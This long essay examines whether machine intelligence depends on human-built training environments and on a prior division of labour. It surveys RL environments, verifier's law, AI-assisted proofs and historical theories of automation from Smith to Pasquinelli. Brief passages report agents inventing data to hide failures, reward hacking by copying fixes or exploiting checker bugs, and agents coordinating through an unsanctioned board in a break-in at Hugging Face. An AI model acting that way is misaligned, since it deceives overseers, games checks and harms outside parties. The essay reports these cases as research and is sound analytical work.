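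AI agents sometimes add structure to a task themselves. In 2025 Zora Wang and colleagues, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared how people and AI agents did the same jobs in fields such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including visual work that people did by hand and by eye. They finished 88% faster than people and cost at least 90% less, but their work was worse, and they sometimes invented data to hide what they had failed to do. Turning an open-ended job into code makes it structured enough for a machine, and here the agents did that themselves. Their lower quality of work suggests that the parts of a job that don't fit into code may be lost.

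The clearest case of agents working beyond the setting people built for them was an attack in July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, which led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Barres and colleagues treat the attack as evidence that agents can form something like an organisation of their own. Fitting into a human organisation may be harder, because an agent there has to learn whose requests count and what its colleagues have left unsaid.

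## Must people build the environments in which AI learns?

An agent that copes with unreliable software at work may have practised on unreliable software during training, in a simulation that people built. Such an agent would depend on people to build the environment where it learned, but not the one where it works. Progress would then depend on how fast people could build such simulations.

### One coding task, step by step

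Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at fixing bugs. An engineer takes a git repository, which stores a program's files and their change history, and restores the files to how they were just before a programmer fixed a bug. The engineer puts this version on an isolated virtual computer with the other software the program needs. The model gets a written instruction to fix the bug, and tools for reading files, editing them and running commands.

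The engineer also supplies automatic tests. Some fail because of the bug and should pass once it is gone. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, so the model can't succeed by breaking something else. The model makes, say, 64 separate attempts, each in a fresh copy of the repository. After each attempt, a grading program runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail.

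The training program then compares the attempts. One common method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If 16 of the 64 succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Many versions also rescale these numbers. It then adjusts the model to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed ones less likely, and repeats the process with other tasks.

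If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers, several of whom wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has only a 6% chance. Developers may discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, so builders have to keep making harder ones.

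In this procedure, people supply a goal and a check, and the model has to work out how to fix the bug. Scaruffi's point about deep learning concerned examples for a network to imitate, which this procedure does not provide. But the model needs an occasional success to learn from, and it usually manages one only because it has already learned from code that people wrote.

The check also has to be hard to cheat. If the engineer leaves the later history in the repository, the model may find the programmer's fix there and copy it. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently put resistance to reward hacking first when describing a good environment, and one founder said it took "many many iterations" to achieve.

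### Builders, prices and expert labour

Specialised start-ups build many of these environments, as do older suppliers of training data such as Mercor and Surge AI. AI developers also build their own, and some work with the companies whose software they want agents to use. The table gives typical prices from Barber and Denain's interviews, except for the website replica, whose price comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

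| What a developer buys | Typical price |
|---|---:|
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Replica of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract for one quarter | often six or seven figures |

A website replica can support hundreds of tasks, and developers reuse it for later models. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of these replicas to develop ChatGPT Agent.

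The computing needed to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, or fragments of text, at $15 per million. With 64 attempts, the computing costs $480 each time a developer trains on the task, or $2,400 for five uses. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has an interest in persuading developers not to buy cheap ones, but its arithmetic explains why a developer might pay $2,000 for a task that works.

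In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. At $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. Barber and Denain compare this with the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026. The two figures are for different companies, but they suggest that developers could afford many more environments if they could get good ones. The interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. One researcher worried that contractors might be using language models to do the work.

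Surge AI's CoreCraft, a simulated online retailer of computer parts, is one example of an environment that experts helped build. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes its databases of customers, staff, products, orders and support requests. People with professional experience filled in realistic details, and experts in customer support designed 150 tasks. A language model judged the results against detailed criteria that experts had written.

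The best model in December 2025, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. Some weaker models searched for graphics cards by "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database spelled the name as one word, and reported that the shop did not stock them. In another task, GPT-5 had to find requests that staff should reclassify as returns, and it missed a customer who wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived. An expert who has handled such requests knows that customers often leave out the word "return", and can build that knowledge into a task.

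Training in this environment also improved performance on tasks outside it. In February 2026, Surge reported that it had trained GLM 4.6, a model with downloadable weights, on CoreCraft tasks. The model's pass rate on tasks held back from training rose from about 25% to 37%, and its scores on three benchmarks from other groups rose by 4.5 to 7.4 percentage points. Surge was testing its own product, but the gains on the outside benchmarks suggest that the model had learned skills that apply beyond CoreCraft's simulated shop.

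### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He calls this "verifier's law." Some tasks, such as sudoku puzzles, are much easier to check than to solve, but checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei predicts that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

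He lists five conditions for easy verification: there is an objectively right answer, a check takes seconds, a computer can check many answers at once, the verdict closely tracks real quality, and the score ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them. The bug-fixing task meets the first three. It does less well on the fourth, since code in METR's study could pass the tests and still not be ready to use. It fails the fifth because the reward is either 1 or 0.

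People can make a task easier to verify by preparing checks in advance. With an answer key, checking a solution to a competition problem only requires comparing two numbers, and a set of tests similarly makes a program easier to check. Verifier's law is therefore consistent with one version of the dependence claim, that AI learns fastest where people have prepared checks. However, the law's prediction about what AI will eventually solve is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that AI will solve an unsolved problem later.

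The part about speed is easier to test. Epoch AI's finding that progress accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics fits the law. The timing also fits, because the acceleration came with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning. On the three measures where progress accelerated, reasoning models' scores rose about two to three times as fast as those of other models.

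Progress on Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML, did not accelerate, although a computer can check its answers too. Models have five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on this setup. If so, developers can train models on a task that a computer can check, but somebody still has to build the environment for practicing it. The evidence is thin, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

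### Mathematics and the proof checker

Mathematics is the hardest case for the claim that machine intelligence depends on environments built by people, because its structure is so complete yet leaves so much undone. In Lean, the language of the Riemann proof, a small program called the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow from what came before. People built Lean and its shared library of definitions and theorems, Mathlib. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that Mathlib already included the statement of the hypothesis and that experts had carefully vetted it. The only direct dependency of Alpöge's code is Mathlib.

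Lean can help with the next step of a proof by reporting which line failed and what remains to be proved. But there are countless valid steps, nearly all of which lead nowhere useful, and Lean does not show which ones are worth trying. The AI models of 2024 also had access to Lean and the statement of the hypothesis but could not prove it. The structured environment alone therefore cannot explain the later success, and most of the change must have come from the models, their training or the people working with them.

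People also have to keep the checker sound. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs that year, and that the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers briefly spiked. A proof that exploited such a bug would be a mathematical form of reward hacking. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but he still built a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. The Lean community used it on the Riemann proof, along with several checkers that others had written independently.

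### Who supplied the ideas?

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. By his account, the two of them combined two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and he then guided the work to the right setting for the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

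Alpöge's example of Claude's contribution concerns an older proof of a related but easier result. That proof relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a root repeats, and it is hard to find an equivalent among whole numbers. Ideas from the simplified setting led the two of them to try imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians and said there were tens of such moments.

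Alpöge has a reason to praise Claude because he works for Anthropic, which makes it. But he also credits himself with the direction of the work. His timeline starts with a mathematical result that OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026 and ends on 16 November with a proof of the more general version of the hypothesis.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes from Alpöge's collaboration with Claude that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He may be right, but a joint success can't establish it. To test the claim, someone would have to give the same model the same time and computing power without Alpöge.

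OpenAI's October results come closer to such a test, though on different problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal model. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said a single agent had produced almost all of the 372 results from a single prompt. People chose the problems and wrote the prompts, but apparently gave the agent no guidance while it worked.

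*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model made progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it tried, or roughly 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by searching through cases. Most were general arguments, and Leech and colleagues judged at least three worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI had withdrawn three others and repaired fourteen. It published the prompts for only ten, so outsiders can't tell whether the other prompts contained hints.

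A later proof from OpenAI shows a model setting itself an intermediate goal. In November, OpenAI released a paper containing its internal model's argument that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, so multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations. OpenAI says it has formalised the result in Lean. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the argument as a proof by contradiction, in which a faster method would make it possible to check a list for repeated items using less computation than the minimum that check requires.

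To complete this argument, the model had to prove a new lower bound on the resources the test needs. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this settled a question open since the 1970s. People had chosen the main question, but the model found this smaller, important one without being asked. OpenAI did not notice that the model had answered it, and two outside mathematicians spotted the result after publication.

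Claude is the named author of an August 2026 paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, whose positions are the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. A note credits Claude with the argument and its verification, while Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* gives the transcript of one agent from a session that Sumner ran that month. Another Claude agent, not a person, had given it an idea to develop. It found that the idea did not work, then used the mathematical object from that idea in a way its instructions had not suggested.

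The division of labour was almost the reverse when Anthropic used Claude agents to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. People had known a proof since the 1990s. During the eleven-day run, the people involved sometimes commented on priorities, but the only Lean code they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's work and proved the statements. They showed that AI can build a huge formal structure from human ideas, which is different from coming up with the ideas.

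If the strongest form of the dependence claim means that people must supply the ideas, it therefore fails in mathematics. People still supplied the checker, most of the definitions and the main questions. It is unclear whether the same ability will appear in areas without such a strict check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, suggests that AI models might solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

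### Environments that machines make

People do not have to write every practice task themselves. AlphaProof, which Thomas Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, learns to prove theorems in Lean. A language model translated about a million problems written by people into some 80 million formal statements, partly by producing several versions of each. Inaccurate translations did little harm, because Lean could still check proofs of the resulting statements. For especially hard problems, AlphaProof generated millions of variations and practised on those first. This helped it solve three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

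In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model both set and solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle required the model to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples. The computer checked the answers by running the code. The model received no reward for setting a puzzle that it always or never solved, and otherwise received more for harder puzzles. This reward rule automates the search for tasks of the right difficulty. Without any practice problems from people, a model with seven billion parameters gained an average of 10.2 percentage points across coding and mathematics benchmarks.

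Yuxiang Wei and colleagues at Meta applied a similar idea to real software in December 2025. Their model put bugs into existing programs, wrote tests that exposed them and then practised fixing them. Its scores on two benchmarks of software repair rose by 10.4 and 7.8 points. It also did better than a version that had practised on problem descriptions and tests supplied by people. The model did most of the engineer's job in the bug-fixing example, except for supplying the program.

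R-Zero, another 2025 system, trained a model without an outside check on its answers. One copy of the model wrote mathematics questions and another answered each one several times, with the most common answer counted as correct. A four-billion-parameter model trained this way gained about 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks. But as the questions became harder over three rounds, the share of these most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%. A vote can reward a mistake that the model makes often, whereas running a program or checking a proof gives a result that doesn't depend on what the model usually answers.

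Machines can generate simulated worlds as well as tasks. In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 inside a learned simulation of the video game *Minecraft*. It became the first agent to obtain a diamond in the game without practising there, though it succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. In February 2026, Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues used language models to generate 1,000 everyday software environments with databases, tools and tests. Agents trained only in these environments improved on benchmarks that the environments were not modelled on.

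All these systems still depended on something people had made. The models in *Absolute Zero* had learned from human text and code, and the researchers chose the kinds of puzzle. Meta's model needed existing software, and Dreamer 4 learned its simulation from recordings of people playing. But human examples are not always necessary. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, without the recorded games that Scaruffi thought a network needed. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. People still supplied the rules and the goal of winning.

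For forecasts, whether further progress requires more work from people matters more than whether they contributed in the past. A model that stops improving whenever it runs out of expert-designed tasks is limited by human labour, whereas a machine that can play against itself forever needs people only to write the rules once. Results from 2025 and early 2026 show that generated practice can replace some of that labour, but they come mostly from small models and short runs, so they don't show how much it can replace.

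In a better experiment, researchers would give a model a fixed collection of human-made text, software and rules, let it generate its own environments for many rounds, and test it after each round on new work from outside that collection. If its scores kept rising, further progress would not require people to build more. If they levelled off and rose again only when people added new tasks, the dependence claim would be right about training. The experiment should include work with no ready-made check, such as choosing a research project, so that the model has to build the check as well. Researchers could then compare the model's assessments with how the projects turned out. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, so checks may be the hardest part of the environment for machines to build.

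## Does the organisation of work come before the machine?

The claim that automation is an effect of earlier organisation is much older than Scaruffi's book. Eighteenth-century economists noticed that when employers split a simple task off from a larger job, someone often invented a machine to do it. The order of events is fairly easy to document, but it is harder to show that dividing the work caused the machine, or that the machine would not have appeared otherwise.

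### Smith's pins and de Prony's tables

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a workshop where one man drew out wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and others finished the pin. Smith thought this arrangement encouraged invention, because someone who does one simple thing all day will look for an easier way to do it. He told of a boy whose job was to open and close a valve on an early steam engine. The boy tied a string from the valve to another part of the engine, which then worked the valve while he went off to play.

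In *Vectors for Workers*, the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli (2025) credits Smith with the first sketch of a labour theory of automation, the view that machines copy a division of labour that already exists among workers. But besides workers, Smith credited many improvements in machinery to people who made machines for a living, and some to scholars who observed many trades.

The mathematician Charles Babbage developed Smith's observation in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). He argued that once each step of a job needs only a simple tool, a machine is those tools joined and driven by one source of power. He believed the same applied to mental work and cited a French project of the 1790s as evidence.

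Gaspard de Prony had to produce a huge set of logarithm tables and took the idea of dividing up the work from Adam Smith. Tarnoff (2025) explains in *The Labor Theory of AI* that a few experts and managers planned the job and did the harder calculations, while a much larger group did basic arithmetic. Babbage wrote that nine tenths of the larger group could only add and subtract, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more.

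They could do the work because of the method of differences. The gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, each 2 larger than the one before. To find the next square without multiplying, someone can add 2 to 7 to get 9, then add 9 to 16 to get 25. Logarithms don't follow such a simple pattern, but over a short stretch, a formula that can be worked out by the same kind of addition comes very close to them. The experts worked out the starting numbers for each stretch and left the additions to others.

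Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do these additions with toothed wheels. One column of wheels held the current number and other columns held its differences, and the mechanism added each column to the next. He completed only a small prototype, and the British government withdrew its support in 1842.

The Difference Engine fits the labour theory better than almost any other machine, but even its invention may not have required de Prony's workers. Johann Helfrich Müller, a German military engineer, described the principle of such a machine in a book published in 1786, several years before de Prony's project began. He needed the method of differences to do this, but not a workforce. De Prony's project did show that people who didn't know what the tables were for could produce them accurately, which made it much easier to believe that a machine could too.

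### The cost of divided work

Babbage also noticed that dividing a job lets an employer buy exactly the amount of each skill it requires. Suppose a cabinet takes ten hours to make, of which two require a craftsman at £30 an hour and eight require only an assistant at £12. If the craftsman does everything, the labour costs £300. If the employer divides the work, the labour costs £60 plus £96, or £156. The employer saves 48% although nobody works any faster.

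This complicates the idea that divided work leads to machines, because dividing a job makes a machine easier to design but less worth buying. A machine that took over the eight simple hours would free £240 worth of the craftsman's time in the undivided workshop, but would save only £96 in wages in the divided one. This may be why Scaruffi's sandwich chain kept its teenager, and it means that a job can be automated long after it is reorganised.

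### Marx, Braverman and Scaruffi

Karl Marx, who had read Babbage, wrote in the notebooks known as the *Grundrisse* that the division of labour makes workers' operations more and more mechanical, until "a mechanism can step into their places". In the conclusion to *The Eye of the Master* (2023), Pasquinelli emphasises Marx's later argument in *Capital* that social relations drive the development of tools and machines. On this view, employers already hired workers for wages and needed a more powerful source of energy as this system expanded, so the steam engine did not create industrial capitalism.

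Marx had earlier seemed to say the opposite, writing that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. Many readers therefore took him for a technological determinist, someone who thinks technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Marx and the Machine* (1984), cites the historian Marc Bloch's evidence that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because it was easier to collect dues at central water mills. If Bloch is right, the lords' power helped decide which mills people used, so Marx's example supports his later view better than his earlier claim.

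Harry Braverman brought this tradition into the twentieth century with *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He studied the methods of Frederick Taylor, who told managers to collect what their workers knew, turn it into rules, and move the planning to an office. Each worker would then receive written instructions at least a day ahead. Braverman argued that such methods deskill workers, leaving them with less knowledge-intensive jobs and less control over them. In his account, unlike Smith's, a manager may want to divide a job to control it, even when the saving is small.

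Braverman also argued that industrial machines owed more to the organisation of labour than to science, and pointed out that the steam engine came before thermodynamics, the science that explains it. This is good evidence that engineers can build a machine before scientists understand it, but it doesn't show that the engine copied anyone's work. A steam engine raises water with pressure and a piston, whereas miners used buckets.

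Scaruffi's version is broader, covering callers, passengers and citizens as well as workers. He calls AI an effect of "a pervasive restructuring of human society and daily life". He says he worries less about the intelligence of machines than about the "vast algorithmic bureaucracies" that people are creating "with or without machines". Marx and Braverman blamed owners and managers for the rules, whereas Scaruffi thinks nearly everyone helps to make them because predictable procedures are convenient.

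The history of the clock partly supports Pasquinelli. He cites Moishe Postone's argument that European towns in the fourteenth century began to organise production and trade by a more abstract kind of time, and that this created the need for more exact clocks. But public clocks also made it practical for a whole town to keep the same hours, so they soon became a cause of the regular schedules that had made them useful.

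### Pasquinelli's four kinds of theory

Pasquinelli sorts explanations of automation into four groups. *AI at Work* (Pasquinelli, Alaimo and Gandini, 2024) had used three, and mentioned the metric theory without giving it a group of its own.

| Theory | Main explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standpoint | Conflict between social groups drives automation | Owners buy machines to weaken strikes |
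| Labour | The division of labour supplies the machine's design | De Prony's tables and the Difference Engine |
| Metric | Ways of measuring work suggest new machines | Statistics from mental testing enter early AI |
| Value | Investors select the machines that raise profits | Mill owners replace water power with steam |

These theories can all be true, but they do not support the historical claim equally. In some value theories, technology develops by its own logic and investors only choose among the results, which is compatible with technological determinism. Andreas Malm's account of steam also concerns a choice. He argues that British mill owners preferred steam because it let them put factories near towns, where they could find workers and impose regular hours. This may explain why steam replaced water power, but not what made it possible to build a steam engine.

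Pasquinelli's own book concentrates on the labour theory. He argues that computing began as the automation of divided mental work, and that modern AI continues this history. One of his main examples is the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s. Pasquinelli says it resembled the brain only superficially and its mathematics came from the statistics psychologists used to analyse mental tests. He calls today's large models "the automation of automation". Engineers used to study a job and design a machine to fit it, whereas one model can now learn the patterns of many jobs from data.

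### Technology as the cause

The economist Robert Heilbroner gave the best-known defence of the opposite view in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He asked whether technology develops in a fixed order, and whether it then determines how people work. He thought the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill, and nuclear power electricity, in any society interested in developing such technology.

He gave three pieces of evidence that technology develops in a fixed order. Different people often make the same invention at about the same time. Technology advances in small steps, so nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Experts can often predict in general terms what will be possible in 25 or 50 years. He attributed this order to the limits of what people know and what they can make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton understood their steam engine well enough, but struggled to get a cylinder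 that fitted its piston.

Money and management seem to have mattered at least as much as the state of engineering in Babbage's failure to complete his calculator, which Heilbroner described as "a machine born too soon". The Swedish inventors Georg and Edvard Scheutz completed a working difference engine in 1853. In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed the calculating part of one of Babbage's designs to a precision that Victorian workshops could have achieved.

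Heilbroner argued that the steam-mill needed workers with less skill who came to the factory and kept its hours, and that more intricate production needs more supervision. But he accepted that there were other causes. Engineers had credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, although Japan had women office workers who hardly used typewriters. He also accepted that designers consider workers' education and wages, so a machine will "reflect, as much as mould" the social relationships of work. He called his position a soft determinism.

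Heilbroner even made the division of labour one of the conditions for new technology. Many specialised industries have to cooperate to produce the equipment for a more advanced machine, and an economy takes a long time to develop them. He and Smith agree that divided work comes first, but for Heilbroner it supplies the means of building a machine rather than a pattern for the machine to copy.

The founders of Mechanize, which sells training tasks to AI developers, make a much bolder version of the argument. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) claim that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose. They write that the tree of technologies is "discovered, not forged". As evidence, they note that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same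 day in 1876, and that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to make aluminium in 1886. They also note that Spanish and Aztec societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, but both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials.

Simultaneous invention shows that individual inventors are often replaceable, but it is weaker evidence that society doesn't matter, because the inventors usually shared a society. Bell and Gray were both looking for ways to send several messages at once along a telegraph wire, which telegraph companies badly wanted. The Aztec case avoids this problem, but it supports the argument less than Barnett and colleagues suggest. They list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures, but people there did not use carts,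 probably because they had no large animals to pull them.

Barnett and colleagues also use AI as an example. They use the chip maker Nvidia's revenue to estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The short gap fits their view that an invention comes soon after the conditions for it are in place. But Nvidia's revenue is what its customers chose to spend, so the date when the computing power became available depended on investors' decisions as well as on physics.

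Their main argument about work is economic. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without any workers. They conclude that firms will eventually automate virtually every job, and that people can delay this but not prevent it. They give similar reasons for the apparent exceptions, nuclear power and human cloning. Nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas could replace it, and cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

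Barnett and colleagues are therefore closer to Scaruffi than they first appear. They say that physical limits and economic incentives determine the path technology takes, and Scaruffi also thought that "the business plan" explained most automation. They disagree with him about whether the incentives could have been different. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies to Mechanize that people can still influence which technologies come first. Even if he is wrong about the final outcome, the order could matter a great deal to anyone living through it. Drago and Mechanize's founders both run technology companies whose plans fit their side of the argument.

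### Two ways to automate a machine tool

A case in which engineers had two ways to automate the same job is a better test than a list of inventions. The historian David Noble found one in the machine tools that cut metal parts, such as lathes and milling machines. A skilled machinist traditionally guided the cutter by turning handles and judging each cut by eye, ear and touch.

In 1946 and 1947, General Electric developed record-playback. A machinist made the first part in the usual way while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. Record-playback lost to numerical control, in which a programmer converts a mathematical description of the part into commands for the cutter. MIT developed numerical control with money from the US Air Force, and according to the notes on *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the military spent $62 million on development alone. The early systems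 performed poorly and were too expensive for small firms, partly because their designers had underestimated how much machinists knew.

Noble concluded that the beliefs and power of the people who choose a technology shape its design, and that struggles between workers and managers determine how a factory uses it. Numerical control appealed to managers because it moved decisions from the machinist to an office. According to Rough Type's *The politics of programming*, large companies embraced it without giving alternatives, including a system called Specialmatic, a chance. Noble expanded the argument into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984), which had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology.

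Engineers in the 1950s had more than one workable design, so technique alone did not decide which was adopted. But record-playback needed a machinist who could make the first part, whereas numerical control could guide a cutter over complicated curves that were very hard to follow by hand. The Air Force wanted such shapes for aircraft, so it had a technical reason for its choice as well as any interest in control.

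Events in Britain help separate these influences. Hamilton (1997) describes four British projects in the mid-1950s to develop automatic controllers for machine tools. The expected market did not appear, and the firms abandoned all the early projects. This fits Noble's view that military money sustained the American version. It also fits Heilbroner's view, since engineers in another country were working on much the same problem at the same time. Both historians can be right if technical knowledge determined what people tried, while the survival of each project depended on buyers.

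B. Kuttner, who ran a company in the field, challenged Noble's account of control in letters to The New York Review of Books in 1984. He wrote that small workshops used numerical control because it suited batches of about 50 to 2,000 parts. For larger batches it paid to build a special machine, and for smaller ones skilled handwork was still profitable. He had never seen a workshop adopt the technology successfully without an experienced machinist in charge. He said that only aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting.

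Kuttner cited an estimate from the National Machine Tool Builders Association that small workshops had about 90% of the machines, but the journalist James Fallows replied with a 1983 survey that contradicts it. In the survey, plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of all machine tools and 60% of the numerically controlled ones. Large plants therefore had no more than their usual share of numerically controlled tools, which also counts against the idea that the technology mainly served big employers. If Kuttner was right about who did the programming, the same machine reduced workers' skill in only one kind of firm. That would support Noble's point about shop floors and weaken Heilbroner's claim that a technology imposes one pattern of work.

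Noble's case also poses a problem for the labour theory. Record-playback copied a worker's movements, and it lost to numerical control, which calculated the cutter's path from geometry. Managers' wish to separate planning from doing may well have helped numerical control succeed, as Braverman's account would predict. That wish would explain why managers chose the machine, but the machine's design still did not come from the machinist's steps.

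### What coming first can show

Heilbroner warned that it is easy to mistake sequence for causation, and his warning applies equally to the labour theory. Pasquinelli (2026), in *Machine, organism and language*, quotes the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who observed in 1951 that people had divided intellectual work among themselves before they began to share it with machines. This is true, but people had also divided a lot of work that no machine took over.

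Suppose employers have divided 900 of 1,000 factory jobs into smaller tasks, and inventors later mechanise a fifth of the divided jobs and a fifth of the others. Of the 200 mechanised jobs, 180 were divided first. A historian who studied only those 200 would find that division came first in 90% of cases, even though it had no effect on which jobs were mechanised. Testing whether division matters requires comparing divided jobs with undivided ones, which statistical studies of labour and machines can sometimes do.

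A growing market may have caused both the division of labour and the machine. Smith wrote that the size of the market limits the division of labour, because a village can't keep a full-time pin-cutter busy. A large market also makes machines worthwhile. If a machine costs £10,000 and saves £1 on each item, it recovers its cost only after 10,000 items. A growing town may therefore get specialised workers first and machines later, even if no inventor studies how the workers divide their jobs.

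Many successful machines, like Grace's self-cleaning oven, reach a result without copying a worker's steps. Several early sewing machine inventors tried to imitate a hand pulling one thread through the cloth. Elias Howe's machine of 1846 instead used a needle with its eye near the point and locked two threads together. The tomato harvester shook the whole plant, which no picker would do. Hall and Héroult's aluminium process passes electricity through a molten mixture, and no group of workers had ever made aluminium that way by hand.

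Someone often had to separate sewing from tailoring, or picking from the rest of farming, before an inventor could work on it, so division of labour is a useful preparation for automation. A defender of the labour theory could make this reply, but it is a much weaker claim than Pasquinelli's, because it explains how inventors identified a problem without explaining where their solution came from.

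### Language models and the labour theory

Pasquinelli's critics have mostly concentrated on his account of modern AI. Tarnoff accepts that Babbage borrowed from factory management, but objects that the main innovations in computing came from military needs, such as breaking codes, aiming artillery and designing the hydrogen bomb. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the US Army commissioned ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables, work it had been paying teams of people to do. In Dretske's terms, the war could have been the triggering cause, and the division of calculation among people one of the structuring causes. Tarnoff's stronger objection is that controlling workers is only one of many uses of computers.

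Marc Kohlbry (2024), reviewing Pasquinelli's book for *Critical Inquiry*, argues that its history of the perceptron does not concretely explain how social relations drive technology. New Left Review's *Unlearning Machines* also finds this link "less well-developed", though it allows that Pasquinelli may have a point at the most abstract level. The perceptron is a difficult case for him because nobody had divided picture recognition into steps. People see a ship at a glance and can't list the steps they took, so there was no procedure for a machine to take over. Researchers turned to neural networks partly because they could not write such procedures.

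Pasquinelli answered Kohlbry in *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies* (2024). He defended his method, restated the labour theory and accused his critic of favouring a rival theory based on value, but did not supply the missing evidence about the perceptron. He also warned against arguing from similarity of form: an analogy can suggest a hypothesis, he wrote, but scholars do not usually build a thesis on one. A year later, *Vectors for Workers* nevertheless asserted a "structural isomorphism", or sameness of form, between labour, automation and commodities, which by his own standard should be the starting point of an investigation.

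He concedes in *AI at Work* that AI did not arise by imitating one specific division of labour, and describes it as a general system that can model many kinds of work. He keeps the labour theory by widening what counts as labour. *Vectors for Workers* states that "all knowledge is a division of labour at large". If so, no machine that learns from people could count against the theory. Alex Levant suggests in *Matteo Pasquinelli’s The Eye of the Master* that human intelligence may also come from social practices, in which case the theory would not distinguish machines from the people who make them.

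In its original form, the theory makes the testable prediction that machines will take over simple, repetitive tasks before complex ones that nobody has divided. For a long time, they mostly did. But language models could write a passable essay in 2022, while in a 2025 test a leading robot model never managed to make a vegetarian sandwich. The sandwich chain had divided its work as thoroughly as any employer could, whereas most people write an essay alone from beginning to end. The large supply of essays on the internet explains this order better than the division of labour does.

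Pasquinelli also expected models to keep needing new material from people. He drew on research into model collapse, in which a model gets worse as it trains on text written by other models, and said in November 2025 that language models were already struggling as a result. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with this view. Automatic checks can remove many of a model's mistakes before it learns from its own work, so training on machine-made material need not make it worse.

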